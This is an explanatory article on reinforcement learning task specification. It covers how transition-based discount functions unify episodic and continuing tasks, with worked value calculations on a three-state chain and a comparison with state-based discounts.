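# Transition-based discount functions as a single way to specify reinforcement learning tasks

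## Episodic tasks, continuing tasks and the constant discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in its surroundings. It receives a number, the reward, after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. To make this aim precise, we have to decide how much later rewards count and when to stop counting them. The usual approach uses a constant, the discount factor, to shrink later rewards and a separate set of conventions for tasks that end. A transition-based discount function replaces both by giving each step the agent can take its own number from 0 to 1.

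### Environment, policy and return

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The states, actions and probabilities together make up the environment. A transition is one step in the environment, from $s$ through $a$ to $s'$.

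Here "environment" means the world without rewards, which are specified separately. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and whose battery is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or recharge. Searching sometimes drains the battery completely. Someone then has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3, and the battery goes back to high. Recharging also takes the battery from low to high, but with a reward of 0. The reward can therefore depend on the action as well as the two states, so the general form of a reward function is $r(s, a, s')$. Sutton and Barto usually put the reward in the same probability table as the next state, which is compact but defines the world and the goal together.

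A policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of behaving: for each state, the probability of choosing each action. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of its future rewards with the late ones scaled down. With a constant discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. An exercise in the textbook has $\gamma = 0.5$ and the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the run is over:

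$$G_0 = -1 + 0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.25 \cdot 6 + 0.125 \cdot 3 + 0.0625 \cdot 2$$
$$\phantom{G_0} = -1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2$$

Without the discount the total would be 12. A quicker way to compute the discounted total is to start at the end and work backwards with the rule $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The last reward gives 2, the step before gives 3 + 0.5 · 2 = 4, and the earlier steps give 8, 6 and again 2. Nearly every reinforcement learning algorithm is based on this rule.

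The value of a state under a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. It is an expectation because the policy and the environment can both involve chance. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values, and many bootstrap, meaning they correct the estimate for one state using their current estimate for the next state, as in the backward rule.

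The choice of $\gamma$ can change which policy is best. In another of the textbook's exercises, an agent goes left or right from a starting state and returns there after two steps. Going left gives rewards of 1 and then 0, while going right gives 0 and then 2. Left is better at $\gamma = 0$, right is better at $\gamma = 0.9$, and they tie at $\gamma = 0.5$. The discount, like the rewards, is therefore part of the task the designer specifies.

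### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Textbooks divide reinforcement learning tasks into episodic and continuing tasks. An episodic task breaks into separate episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, and then the agent is reset to a starting state, which may be fixed or random. How one episode went does not affect the next. The final step $T$ usually differs between episodes, but the return is a sum of finitely many rewards, so it is finite even without a discount.

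A continuing task has no such breaks. Sutton and Barto give the examples of controlling an ongoing industrial process and a robot with a long life. The undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite in such a task, as it is when every step gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards, the discounted sum is finite. For a constant reward of 1 it is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The textbook's condition for values to exist reflects the division between continuing and episodic tasks, since it requires either $\gamma$ below 1 or a policy that is certain to reach an end eventually from every state.

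Episodic tasks sometimes need a discount. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot in a maze that gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. The robot shows no improvement, because escaping after ten thousand steps earns the same as escaping after ten. A discount below 1 or a reward of −1 per step would fix this.

In their pole-balancing example, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, and the pole is reset to vertical after each failure. One can treat this as an episodic task with a reward of 1 for each step without failure, so that the return is the number of steps until the pole falls. One can also treat it as a continuing task with a discount and a reward of −1 for each failure and 0 otherwise. If the pole stays up for $K$ more steps, the next failure then contributes $-\gamma^K$ to the return, and later failures contribute smaller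 amounts because the sum continues past the reset. A third version, from an exercise, keeps these rewards and the discount but makes the task episodic, so the return is just $-\gamma^K$. The cart, pole, resets and rewards are the same in the last two versions, which differ only in whether the return includes rewards from after the reset.

Sutton and Barto do not draw that conclusion. The wider literature on Markov decision processes classifies tasks by whether they last a fixed number of steps, an unknown but finite number, or forever. Sutton and Barto prefer the terms "episodic" and "continuing" because they think the tasks differ in the nature of the interaction, which they consider more fundamental than a difference in the objective. The pole-balancing task is hard to reconcile with that view, since the interaction is the same under either label.

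### The absorbing state

To avoid writing everything twice, the textbook joins the two kinds of task in a single notation. The end of an episode becomes the entry into an absorbing state, an added state that leads only to itself and yields only rewards of 0. In the book's illustration the agent passes through three ordinary states, collects 1, 1 and 1, and then receives 0 forever. The sum is 3 whether one stops after three rewards or goes on to infinity. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, again either way. One formula now covers both kinds of task:

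$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} R_k$$

where $T$ may be infinite or $\gamma$ may be 1, "but not both". The convention was already common by then. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, mention it in passing as an equivalent way to define values in episodic tasks.

An absorbing state works for defining the return, but it doesn't describe what the agent does after an episode ends. No transition leads out of the absorbing state, so an agent that followed the model literally would finish one episode and receive only zero rewards from then on. Martha White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this objection and adds that in practice the agent is "teleported" to a start state. The surrounding program carries out this jump, which is not part of the formal model.

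There are then two transition graphs. The return is defined on one that ends in an absorbing state, while the agent's actual experience follows another that loops back to the start. This mismatch also affects the calculation of how often the agent visits each state, which matters when the values are approximate. In the first graph, the agent is nearly always in the absorbing state in the long run. That result is useless, so the usual calculation leaves the absorbing state out. The absorbing state also changes the environment in order to express something about the task, by adding a state that corresponds to nothing in the world.

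### What the division costs

White complains that the two kinds of task typically need different algorithm specifications and different convergence proofs (arguments that a learning procedure settles on an answer). The textbook supports the point about algorithms. In its chapter on methods that adjust a policy directly, the theory begins with the statement that the two cases "have to be treated separately to some extent". The chapter also gives a separate version for each case of the same actor–critic method, which learns a policy and a value function at the same time.

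The episodic version has two nested loops. The outer loop starts each episode by putting the agent in an initial state and clearing the eligibility traces, a running record of how much credit recent states and actions should get for what happens next. The inner loop runs until the state is terminal, and a remark in brackets sets the estimated value of a terminal state to 0. The continuing version has a single endless loop with no terminal state, and it never clears the traces.

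The two versions differ partly because they have different objectives. For continuing tasks, that chapter drops the discount and maximizes the average reward per step, so its algorithm has to keep a running estimate of that average. This difference would remain no matter how episode endings were handled. But the nested loops and the bracketed remark exist only because the end of an episode is a special event.

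One of White's examples from theory is Tagorti and Scherrer's 2015 result on how fast a least-squares learning method converges. They derived it for continuing tasks with a constant discount below 1. Extending it to episodic tasks required a further argument, even though the method is much the same.

Some algorithms still include hand-written resets that they don't need. *GQ(λ) Quick Reference and Implementation Guide* (Adam White and Sutton, 2017) describes a learning rule whose discount can vary from state to state, but its pseudocode still loops over episodes, sets the trace to zero at the start of each, and runs until the state is terminal. The update ends by multiplying the trace by the discount of the state just entered, so if that discount is 0 at the end of an episode, the trace is already zero when the next episode starts. After the first episode, the outer loop only needs to move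 the agent to a new start state.

### Discounts that vary, 1995 to 2014

The idea that a discount need not be constant was more than twenty years old when White published her paper, and most of the earlier work was by Richard Sutton and his collaborators. *TD Models* (Sutton, 1995) aimed to mix predictions on different time scales within one model of the world, though only for an agent whose behaviour is fixed. White cites it as an early source of discounts that depend on the state. *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning*, by Precup and Sutton, then extended the approach to actions and control. Options followed in 1999. An option consists of a policy, a set of states where it may start, and a probability $\beta(s)$ of stopping in each state. An option that runs for $k$ steps scales whatever follows it by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a one-step option has an effective discount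 of 0.9 and a five-step option one of about 0.59. The underlying $\gamma$ was still constant, but the discount between one decision and the next varied with when the option stopped.

Maei and Sutton (2010), in *GQ(lambda)*, gave a learning algorithm for predictions of this kind that also works off-policy, meaning that the agent can learn about one policy while following another. Their version also had a stopping probability for each state. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, treated the discount itself as a way to specify the stopping probability, so that a constant discount $\gamma$ means a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending on each step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns 1 per step then expects a total of 10 before the end, which equals the discounted sum. This chance can vary between states, so *Horde* used a function $\gamma(s)$, where $1-\gamma(s)$ is the probability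 of ending on arrival in state $s$.

Horde was a robot architecture in which many small learners, or "demons", each predicted something different from one shared stream of experience. Resetting the robot for one learner would have interrupted the others, so the paper introduced pseudo-termination, where the sum being predicted stops but the stream of experience continues. For example, a prediction about a race may stop at the halfway mark, while a prediction for the racer's spouse, who cares only about when the racer gets home for dinner, can stop when the racer arrives home.

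In the 2014 revision of their guide, Adam White and Sutton noted that a special reward for finishing doesn't need its own function, since the ordinary reward function can include it. That reward function took the whole transition as input, $r(s, a, s')$, while the discount still took only a state, $\gamma(s)$.

Martha White's proposal, first circulated in 2016, makes the discount a function of the state, action and next state, $\gamma(s, a, s')$. An episode ends at any transition with a discount of 0, and the agent moves to a start state as its next step in the environment. The discount is then part of the task description, along with the reward function, a set of policies and a weighting of the states by interest, while the environment stays the same.

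## The task definition and the discount on each transition

### The environment and the four parts of a task

White writes the environment as a triple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \Pr)$: the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, where $\Pr(s, a, s')$ is the same quantity as $p(s' \mid s, a)$ above. The goal comes from a task, $(\mathcal{P}, r, \gamma, i)$, which sits on top of the environment:

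- $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of policies.
- $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for a transition and can be any real number.
- $\gamma(s, a, s')$ is the discount for a transition and lies between 0 and 1.
- $i(s)$ is the interest in a state and can be any number from 0 upward.

White includes a set of policies $\mathcal{P}$ in the task definition so that it covers prediction as well as control. In prediction, the goal is to estimate how much reward a given policy will bring, so $\mathcal{P}$ contains only that policy. In control, the agent searches for the best policy in $\mathcal{P}$, which could be every policy that some collection of adjustable weights can produce.

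The interest function expresses how much we care about accurate values in each state. It doesn't change the true values, but it matters when the learner has to approximate them, because improving the estimate in one state may then worsen the estimate in another. White describes an interest of 1 everywhere as the typical case. A designer who cares about only part of the environment can set the interest to 1 there and to 0 elsewhere, and intermediate or larger numbers are also allowed. *Preferential Temporal Difference Learning* explains that in emphatic temporal-difference learning, the interest adjusts how strongly the learner updates each state it passes through.

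White illustrates the split between environment and task with an office in which one agent has to get to the kitchen and another to the conference room. The corridors and doors are the same for both. We could give both agents a reward of −1 per step and set the discount to 0 on every transition into the kitchen for the first task and into the conference room for the second. A robot on its way to the conference room might then pass through the kitchen. The return for the kitchen task ends at that point, but the robot keeps going, and both agents can learn from its experience along the way.

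White objects to the usual specifications because they couple the environment's dynamics with the learning objective. This causes practical problems when many learners share one stream of experience, as in *Horde*. If each task adds its own states to mark its endings, the learners no longer share a set of states. The programmer then finds it harder to share features and computation between them, and a theorist has to analyse several environments instead of one.

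### The return as a sum of products

With a discount on each transition, the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left( \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma(s_{t+j}, a_{t+j}, s_{t+j+1}) \right) R_{t+k+1}$$

The product for $k = 0$ has no factors and equals 1, so the next reward always counts in full. If we write $\gamma_{t+1}$ for the discount on the transition from time $t$ to time $t+1$, the sum begins

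$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} R_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2} R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

and the backward rule becomes $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} G_{t+1}$. The only change from the ordinary rule is the subscript on $\gamma$.

If every transition has the same discount $\gamma$, the product of $k$ discounts is $\gamma^k$ and the formula gives the usual return. If a transition has a discount of 0, every later product contains that zero, so later rewards add nothing to the return. The table below repeats the textbook's five rewards with discounts that vary. We fill in the last column from the bottom up.

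| Transition | Reward | Discount | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 · 8 = 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 · 6 = 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 + 0 · 4.8 = 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 + 0.9 · 2 = 4.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The third transition's reward of 6 still counts in full, because a transition's discount applies only to the rewards that come after it. The zero discount also doesn't affect returns that start later. A new return of 4.8 starts at the fourth transition.

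Transition-based discount functions also appear outside reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a mathematical text on planning, replaces the constant discount with a function $\beta(x, a, x')$ of the current state, the action and the next state. It calls this "state-dependent discounting", although the discount also depends on the action. The discounts can be any non-negative number, even above 1. The standard results on optimal policies follow if all the discounts stay below some bound $b < 1$, and the text also gives a weaker condition. White's discounts can equal 1 but not exceed it, so many of her tasks, including her chain example, fail the simple condition.

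### A three-state chain

The chain has states $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ and two actions, left and right. The agent starts in $s_1$, and the goal is to go right from $s_3$, which takes the agent back to $s_1$. Every step has a reward of −1. Every transition has a discount of 1 except the one that reaches the goal:

$$\gamma(s_3, \text{right}, s_1) = 0$$

Take a policy that goes right 75% of the time in every state, and suppose that going left in $s_1$ leaves the agent in $s_1$. The actions always have the same effect, so the only chance involved is in the policy. The value of each state is the reward of −1 plus the average of what follows:

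$$v(s_1) = -1 + 0.75\, v(s_2) + 0.25\, v(s_1)$$
$$v(s_2) = -1 + 0.75\, v(s_3) + 0.25\, v(s_1)$$
$$v(s_3) = -1 + 0.75 \cdot 0 \cdot v(s_1) + 0.25\, v(s_2)$$

The first equation simplifies to $v(s_1) = v(s_2) - 4/3$, and the third to $v(s_3) = -1 + 0.25\, v(s_2)$. Putting both into the second leaves a single unknown:

$$v(s_2) = -\tfrac{25}{12} + \tfrac{7}{16}\, v(s_2)$$

The solution is $v(s_2) = -100/27$, about −3.70. The other two values are then $v(s_1) = -136/27$, about −5.04, and $v(s_3) = -52/27$, about −1.93.

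Because each step gives a reward of −1, these values are the negatives of the expected numbers of steps to the goal. An agent that always goes right needs 3, 2 and 1 steps, so its values are −3, −2 and −1. The 75% policy, which sometimes turns back, needs about two more steps on average from the start. In White's terms, finding the values for this policy is a task in which $\mathcal{P}$ has one member. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains all policies and the agent has to choose the best, it should go right every time.

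If the agent goes right four times from $s_1$, it passes through $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_1$ and ends in $s_2$. The return from the first step is −3 because the zero discount on the third transition removes all later rewards. The agent still moves from $s_3$ to $s_1$ according to the transition probabilities, receives its reward of −1, and takes its fourth step from $s_1$ as usual. The reward for that fourth step belongs to the return that starts when the agent arrives back in $s_1$.

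If a new episode can begin in several states, the last transition can lead to each of them with the probability that an episode starts there, and all of these transitions have a discount of 0. Defining the environment therefore requires deciding how the world restarts. For a game that restarts, or a pole that someone stands upright again, this seems more accurate than an absorbing state.

The value $v(s_1)$ has full weight in the equation for $s_2$ and zero weight in the equation for $s_3$, because moving from $s_2$ to $s_1$ is a setback within the current attempt, while moving from $s_3$ to $s_1$ starts a new one. A discount that depended only on the state entered would treat both transitions alike and give wrong values on this chain.

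Suppose the rewards stay the same but the discounts change. If the transition to the goal also had a discount of 1, the agent would add up −1 forever and no state would have a finite value. If every transition, including that one, had a discount of 0.9, the agent would receive −1 on every step without end under any policy. Every state would then have a value of $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, and the agent would have no reason to go right. Restoring the discount of 0 on the transition to the goal and keeping 0.9 elsewhere fixes this. An agent that always goes right then gets a return of $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -2.71$ from the start, and turning back would lower this return.

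The chain also shows what the interest function does. In the long run, the 75% policy spends 13/34 of its steps in $s_1$, 12/34 in $s_2$ and 9/34 in $s_3$, with no absorbing state to exclude. Suppose a learner has to use one value estimate for both $s_2$ and $s_3$. White weights the error in each state by the frequency of visits times the interest. With an interest of 1 everywhere, the estimate that minimizes the weighted squared error is the average of −3.70 and −1.93, weighted 12 to 9, or about −2.94. If the interest in $s_3$ is 0, the best estimate is −3.70, which is correct for $s_2$ and wrong by about 1.8 for $s_3$.

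### Random discounts and the chance of stopping

So far each transition has had one fixed discount. In an appendix, White considers a more general model in which chance decides both the reward and the discount, with probabilities $\Pr(r, \gamma \mid s, a, s')$. It turns out that this adds nothing to the expected values. Once we know the next state, $v(s')$ is a fixed number, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s, a, s'\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s, a, s'\,] + \mathbb{E}[\,\gamma \mid s, a, s'\,]\; v(s')$$

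We can therefore replace the random discount with its mean for that transition and get the same equations for the values. The reward and the discount can be correlated, because the mean of a sum doesn't depend on correlation. But the sampled discount must not provide information about the future beyond what $s'$ provides. If a hidden fault lowered both the discount and the later rewards, averaging the discount separately would give the wrong answer. The Markov property rules this out by requiring the state to include any such fault.

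In one special case, the discount is either 1 or 0. If it is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.9, so a 10% chance of stopping gives the same expected values as a fixed discount of 0.9. This is the stopping probability from *Horde*, applied to each transition separately. The product of the discounts that multiply a reward is the probability that the task is still going when the reward arrives.

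*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant discount may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. For example, a robot is more likely to break on stairs than in a corridor, and the risk is higher still if it runs. The function $\gamma(s, a, s')$ can represent both dependencies.

That paper differs from White on where the discount belongs. It counts $\gamma$ as part of the environment when $\gamma$ stands for a real chance that something outside the agent's control ends the run, while White puts every discount in the task. The expected values are the same either way. For a robot that someone may actually switch off, the environment seems the more natural place, since the risk is a fact about the world and applies to every task the robot has. White's choice better fits the predictions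 in *Horde*, where the sum stops but the robot carries on.

Sometimes the chance of stopping depends on more than the latest transition. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), something outside the agent, such as a human supervisor, may end a run with a probability $\rho(C)$ that depends on the total cost $C$ the agent has accumulated so far. The paper adds this total to the state and treats $1 - \rho(C)$ as a state-dependent discount. Estimating values with such a discount improved performance significantly. Adding the total to the state would also make the problem fit White's definition, although the state would be larger.

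The equivalence also depends on when the stop happens. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) convert a discount to a chance of stopping by sending the agent to an absorbing state instead of $s'$ with probability $1-\gamma$. If the reward depends on $s'$, the agent collects it only when it reaches $s'$, so they divide the reward by $\gamma$ to keep the average the same. In White's version, the agent completes the transition and collects the reward before the discount applies, so no correction is necessary.

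### Equal averages, different spreads

Replacing a random discount by its mean preserves expected values but can greatly change the spread of the returns. Su and colleagues show this with a single state, a reward of −0.2 per step and a discount of 0.9. With the discount, the return is $-0.2/(1-0.9) = -2$ on every run. If there is no discount and each run instead stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the average return is still −2, but 10% of runs stop after one step and return −0.2, while about 12% last more than 20 steps and return less than −4. The standard deviation is about 1.9, compared with 0 for the discounted return.

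An agent that maximizes the expected return has no use for this information, and most reinforcement learning is of that kind. It matters to an agent that wants to avoid bad outcomes. Su and colleagues use the entropic risk measure, which for a random return $X$ and a degree of caution $\beta > 0$ is

$$\text{ERM}_\beta[X] = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta X}\right]$$

As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary mean, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the worst returns. The discounted return in the example never varies, so its risk-averse value is −2 for every $\beta$. With random stopping, the value is about −6.1 at $\beta = 0.5$. It is minus infinity once $\beta$ reaches about 0.53, because the weight on very long runs then grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks.

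The best policy can also change. The entropic measure depends on the scale of the rewards, and an agent that uses it is almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. A discount of 0.9 shrinks the stakes to about 35% of their original size after ten steps, so the agent may take a gamble late in a run that it would have refused in the same state at the start. Su and colleagues note that optimal policies for the discounted version may therefore have to depend on the time step. With a real chance of stopping instead of a discount, the stakes stay at full size throughout the run, and they prove that a policy that depends only on the current state is enough whenever the optimal value is finite.

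## Discounts on transitions compared with discounts on states

A state-based discount $\gamma(s')$ depends only on the state the agent enters. Before White proposed transition-based discounts, she used this form, familiar from *Horde*, in work such as *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Mahmood, Yu, White and colleagues, 2015). A state-based discount is the special case of $\gamma(s, a, s')$ in which all transitions into the same state have the same discount. The general form is therefore useful only if two transitions into the same state sometimes need different discounts.

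Discounts on states can often specify a task without adding states to it. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) gives an example with five states in a row and a reward of 1 on every step. The two end states have a discount of 0 and the three middle states have a discount of 1. For a policy that always goes right, the values from left to right are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The agent keeps moving after it reaches an end. The example needs no added states because every arrival at either end should stop the return.

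### The three-state chain with discounts on states

In White's three-state chain, the transitions into $s_1$ do need different discounts. The discount is 0 from $s_3$, and 1 from $s_2$ or from $s_1$ itself, where going left bumps into a wall. With only one discount per state, we have to assign the 0 to a state, and White considers $s_1$ and $s_3$. As before, each step gives a reward of −1, the policy goes right 75% of the time, and the other discounts are 1.

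With $\gamma(s_1) = 0$, every term that contains $v(s_1)$ disappears:

$$v(s_1) = -1 + 0.75\, v(s_2)$$
$$v(s_2) = -1 + 0.75\, v(s_3)$$
$$v(s_3) = -1 + 0.25\, v(s_2)$$

With $\gamma(s_3) = 0$, the term with $v(s_3)$ disappears instead:

$$v(s_1) = -1 + 0.75\, v(s_2) + 0.25\, v(s_1)$$
$$v(s_2) = -1 + 0.25\, v(s_1)$$
$$v(s_3) = -1 + 0.75\, v(s_1) + 0.25\, v(s_2)$$

| State | Correct value | With $\gamma(s_1)=0$ | With $\gamma(s_3)=0$ |
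|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | −136/27 ≈ −5.04 | −34/13 ≈ −2.62 | −28/9 ≈ −3.11 |
| $s_2$ | −100/27 ≈ −3.70 | −28/13 ≈ −2.15 | −16/9 ≈ −1.78 |
| $s_3$ | −52/27 ≈ −1.93 | −20/13 ≈ −1.54 | −34/9 ≈ −3.78 |

The zero discount on $s_1$ correctly cuts off the return at the goal, but it also does so when the agent falls back from $s_2$ or bumps into the wall in $s_1$. These setbacks then count as finishing, so all three values are too high. The zero discount on $s_3$ cuts off the return one step early, on the way from $s_2$ to $s_3$, and fails to cut it off at the goal. The return from $s_3$ then continues into the next attempt, so $s_3$ has the lowest value of the three even though it is nearest the goal.

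The errors are worse for an agent that chooses its own actions. With $\gamma(s_1) = 0$, the best action in $s_1$ is to go left into the wall, for a return of −1, so the agent never leaves its starting state. With $\gamma(s_3) = 0$, an agent in $s_3$ gets −2 by stepping back to $s_2$ and −3 by going on to the goal, so it moves back and forth between $s_2$ and $s_3$ forever. In White's taxi experiment, a taxi with a state-based discount similarly keeps circling the pickup point.

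No state-based discounts between 0 and 1 give the correct values for these three states. If we put the correct values into the equations and solve for the discounts, the only solution is $\gamma(s_1) = -0.125$, $\gamma(s_2) = 1.51$ and $\gamma(s_3) \approx 1.98$, all outside that range.

### A hypothetical state for each transition

Adding a hypothetical state $s_4$ fixes the problem. Going right from $s_3$ now leads to $s_4$, with the usual reward of −1, and every action from $s_4$ leads to $s_1$ with a reward of 0. We set $\gamma(s_4) = 0$ and every other discount to 1. The discount of 0 now applies only when the agent reaches the goal, and the equations for the three real states are the original ones. Sutton and Barto do much the same when they keep a former terminal state in the stream of experience and set their termination function to 0 there.

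White's Theorem 2 extends this repair to any environment and any transition-based discount. For each combination of $s$, $a$ and $s'$, it adds a hypothetical state $f_{sas'}$ between $s$ and $s'$. With bars for the new quantities, the construction is:

- **Probabilities.** In $s$, action $a$ leads to $f_{sas'}$ with probability $\Pr(s, a, s')$. In $f_{sas'}$, every action leads to $s'$ with probability 1.
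- **Rewards.** The step from $s$ to $f_{sas'}$ gives $r(s, a, s')$. The step from $f_{sas'}$ to $s'$ gives 0.
- **Discounts.** The hypothetical state carries the discount of its transition, $\bar\gamma(f_{sas'}) = \gamma(s, a, s')$. Every real state has $\bar\gamma(s) = 1$.

The policy stays the same in the real states. In the hypothetical states it picks actions at random, which makes no difference.

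To show that the values of the real states don't change, we start with a hypothetical state. Its reward is 0 and the next state has a discount of 1, so

$$\bar v(f_{sas'}) = 0 + 1 \cdot \bar v(s') = \bar v(s')$$

For a real state, the value is the reward plus the discounted value of the hypothetical state that follows:

$$\bar v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \Pr(s, a, s') \left[ r(s, a, s') + \bar\gamma(f_{sas'})\, \bar v(f_{sas'}) \right]$$

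Now we replace $\bar\gamma(f_{sas'})$ by $\gamma(s, a, s')$ and $\bar v(f_{sas'})$ by $\bar v(s')$:

$$\bar v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \Pr(s, a, s') \left[ r(s, a, s') + \gamma(s, a, s')\, \bar v(s') \right]$$

This is the equation for $v(s)$ in the original environment. If it has only one solution, then $\bar v(s) = v(s)$ for every real state.

Along a single run, the rewards are now $R_1, 0, R_2, 0, R_3, \ldots$ and the discounts are $\gamma_1, 1, \gamma_2, 1, \ldots$. The return is $R_1 + \gamma_1 \cdot 0 + \gamma_1 R_2 + \cdots$, which equals the original return. Since this holds for every run, the average and spread of returns also stay the same.

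The second half of the theorem is about the stationary distribution, the long-run share of steps that the agent spends in each state. In the original environment, the share $d(j)$ of a state $j$ must equal the total flow into it:

$$d(j) = \sum_s \sum_a d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s) \Pr(s, a, j)$$

In the new environment every second step is in a hypothetical state, which suggests these shares:

$$\bar d(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(s), \qquad \bar d(f_{sas'}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s) \Pr(s, a, s')$$

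The shares in each group add up to one half, so the total is 1. The flow into each state also equals its share. The agent can enter $f_{sas'}$ only from $s$, and the flow along that route is $\tfrac{1}{2} d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s) \Pr(s, a, s')$, as required. It can enter a real state $j$ only from the hypothetical states that lead there. Their shares add up to half the right-hand side of the balance equation, which is $\tfrac{1}{2} d(j)$. Dividing the real states' shares by their total of one half gives back $d$.

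White notes that this fills a gap, because earlier theory used state-based discounts for episodic problems without showing that the stationary distribution matched. It also means many existing results for state-based discounts should carry over to transition-based ones.

However, the chain may be periodic, meaning that it moves between groups of states in a fixed cycle. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) cites the standard result that the probability of being in each state converges only if the chain is aperiodic. White's construction alternates between real and hypothetical states, so it has a period of two. The long-run share of time spent in each state still exists, but the probability of being in $s$ at step $t$ keeps switching between zero and a positive number. A proof that assumes these probabilities converge would need adjusting. The same problem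 can occur without hypothetical states. For example, the three-state chain has a period of three if the agent always goes right.

### How many states the repair needs

With $n$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, there are $|\mathcal{A}| n^2$ combinations of $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and adding the real states gives a total of $|\mathcal{A}| n^2 + n$ states. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions would grow to 40,100 states, and the three-state chain to 21.

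White presents this as the worst case and says she chose the simple construction to keep the proof readable. The chain needed only 4 states because only one transition had an unusual discount. Transitions into the same state with the same discount can also share a hypothetical state. If all the discounts are 0 or 1, each real state needs at most one extra state, so the environment with 100 states needs at most 200 in total. If all episodes restart from the same distribution of start states, a single extra state can handle every ending. A designer would need close to 40,100 states only if nearly every transition had its own discount.

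It is also possible to avoid the in-between steps by turning each pair of consecutive states into a single new state. Ma and Yu (2016) do this for rewards in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, attaching each reward to the new state so that the spread of the total reward is preserved. A common shortcut replaces $r(s, a, s')$ with its average over the next state, which preserves the expected total but not its spread. In their example, a warehouse holds at most two items and the manager orders stock twice. The best expected total is 6.5625 with either kind of reward, but the best achievable probability of a total of at least 9 is 0.3125 with the real rewards and 0.1875 with the averaged ones. *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (2022) uses a related device, pairing each state with the reward just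 received, mostly for mathematical convenience.

The same device works for discounts if we pair each state with the discount on the transition into it. The chain again has four states, $(s_1, 0)$, $(s_1, 1)$, $(s_2, 1)$ and $(s_3, 1)$, but each transition still takes one step. The agent spends 27/136 of its steps in $(s_1, 0)$ and 25/136 in $(s_1, 1)$, which add up to the original 13/34 for $s_1$ without renormalizing. This version avoids several of the drawbacks that White identifies in state-based discounts. However, a program that passes along the latest discount with each state is in effect already using a transition-based discount.

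The averaging shortcut is worse for discounts than for rewards, because it changes even the expected values. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, with value 10 and discount 0, or state B, with value 0 and discount 1. The correct expected discounted value is 0.5 · 0 · 10 + 0.5 · 1 · 0 = 0. Replacing both discounts with their average of 0.5 gives 0.5 · 0.5 · 10 = 2.5. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, adopt White's idea with a discount that depends only on the current observation and action. This is enough for the chain, where going right from $s_3$ always reaches the goal, but it would not be enough if that move sometimes failed.

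### Whether the transition form is necessary

White writes that transition-based discounting is "necessary" for specifying episodic and continuing tasks in a unified way, but she writes in her appendix that transition-based and state-based discounts have equal representational abilities. These statements are compatible because the first assumes that the task specification stays separate from the environment. The chain shows that transition-based discounts are necessary when we can't change the environment, while Theorem 2 shows that state-based discounts can do everything transition-based ones can if we may add states.

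How much this matters depends on how the designer defined the environment's states. The chain has no goal state, since going right from $s_3$ leads straight back to the start. If the designer had added a goal state where the agent spends a step before restarting, a discount of 0 on that state would have worked. In White's office example, the kitchen is a room, so a state-based discount of 0 there works without any change to the corridors. Transition-based discounts become necessary when an event ends the return, such as passing through a door in one direction, and the next state doesn't show whether the event happened.

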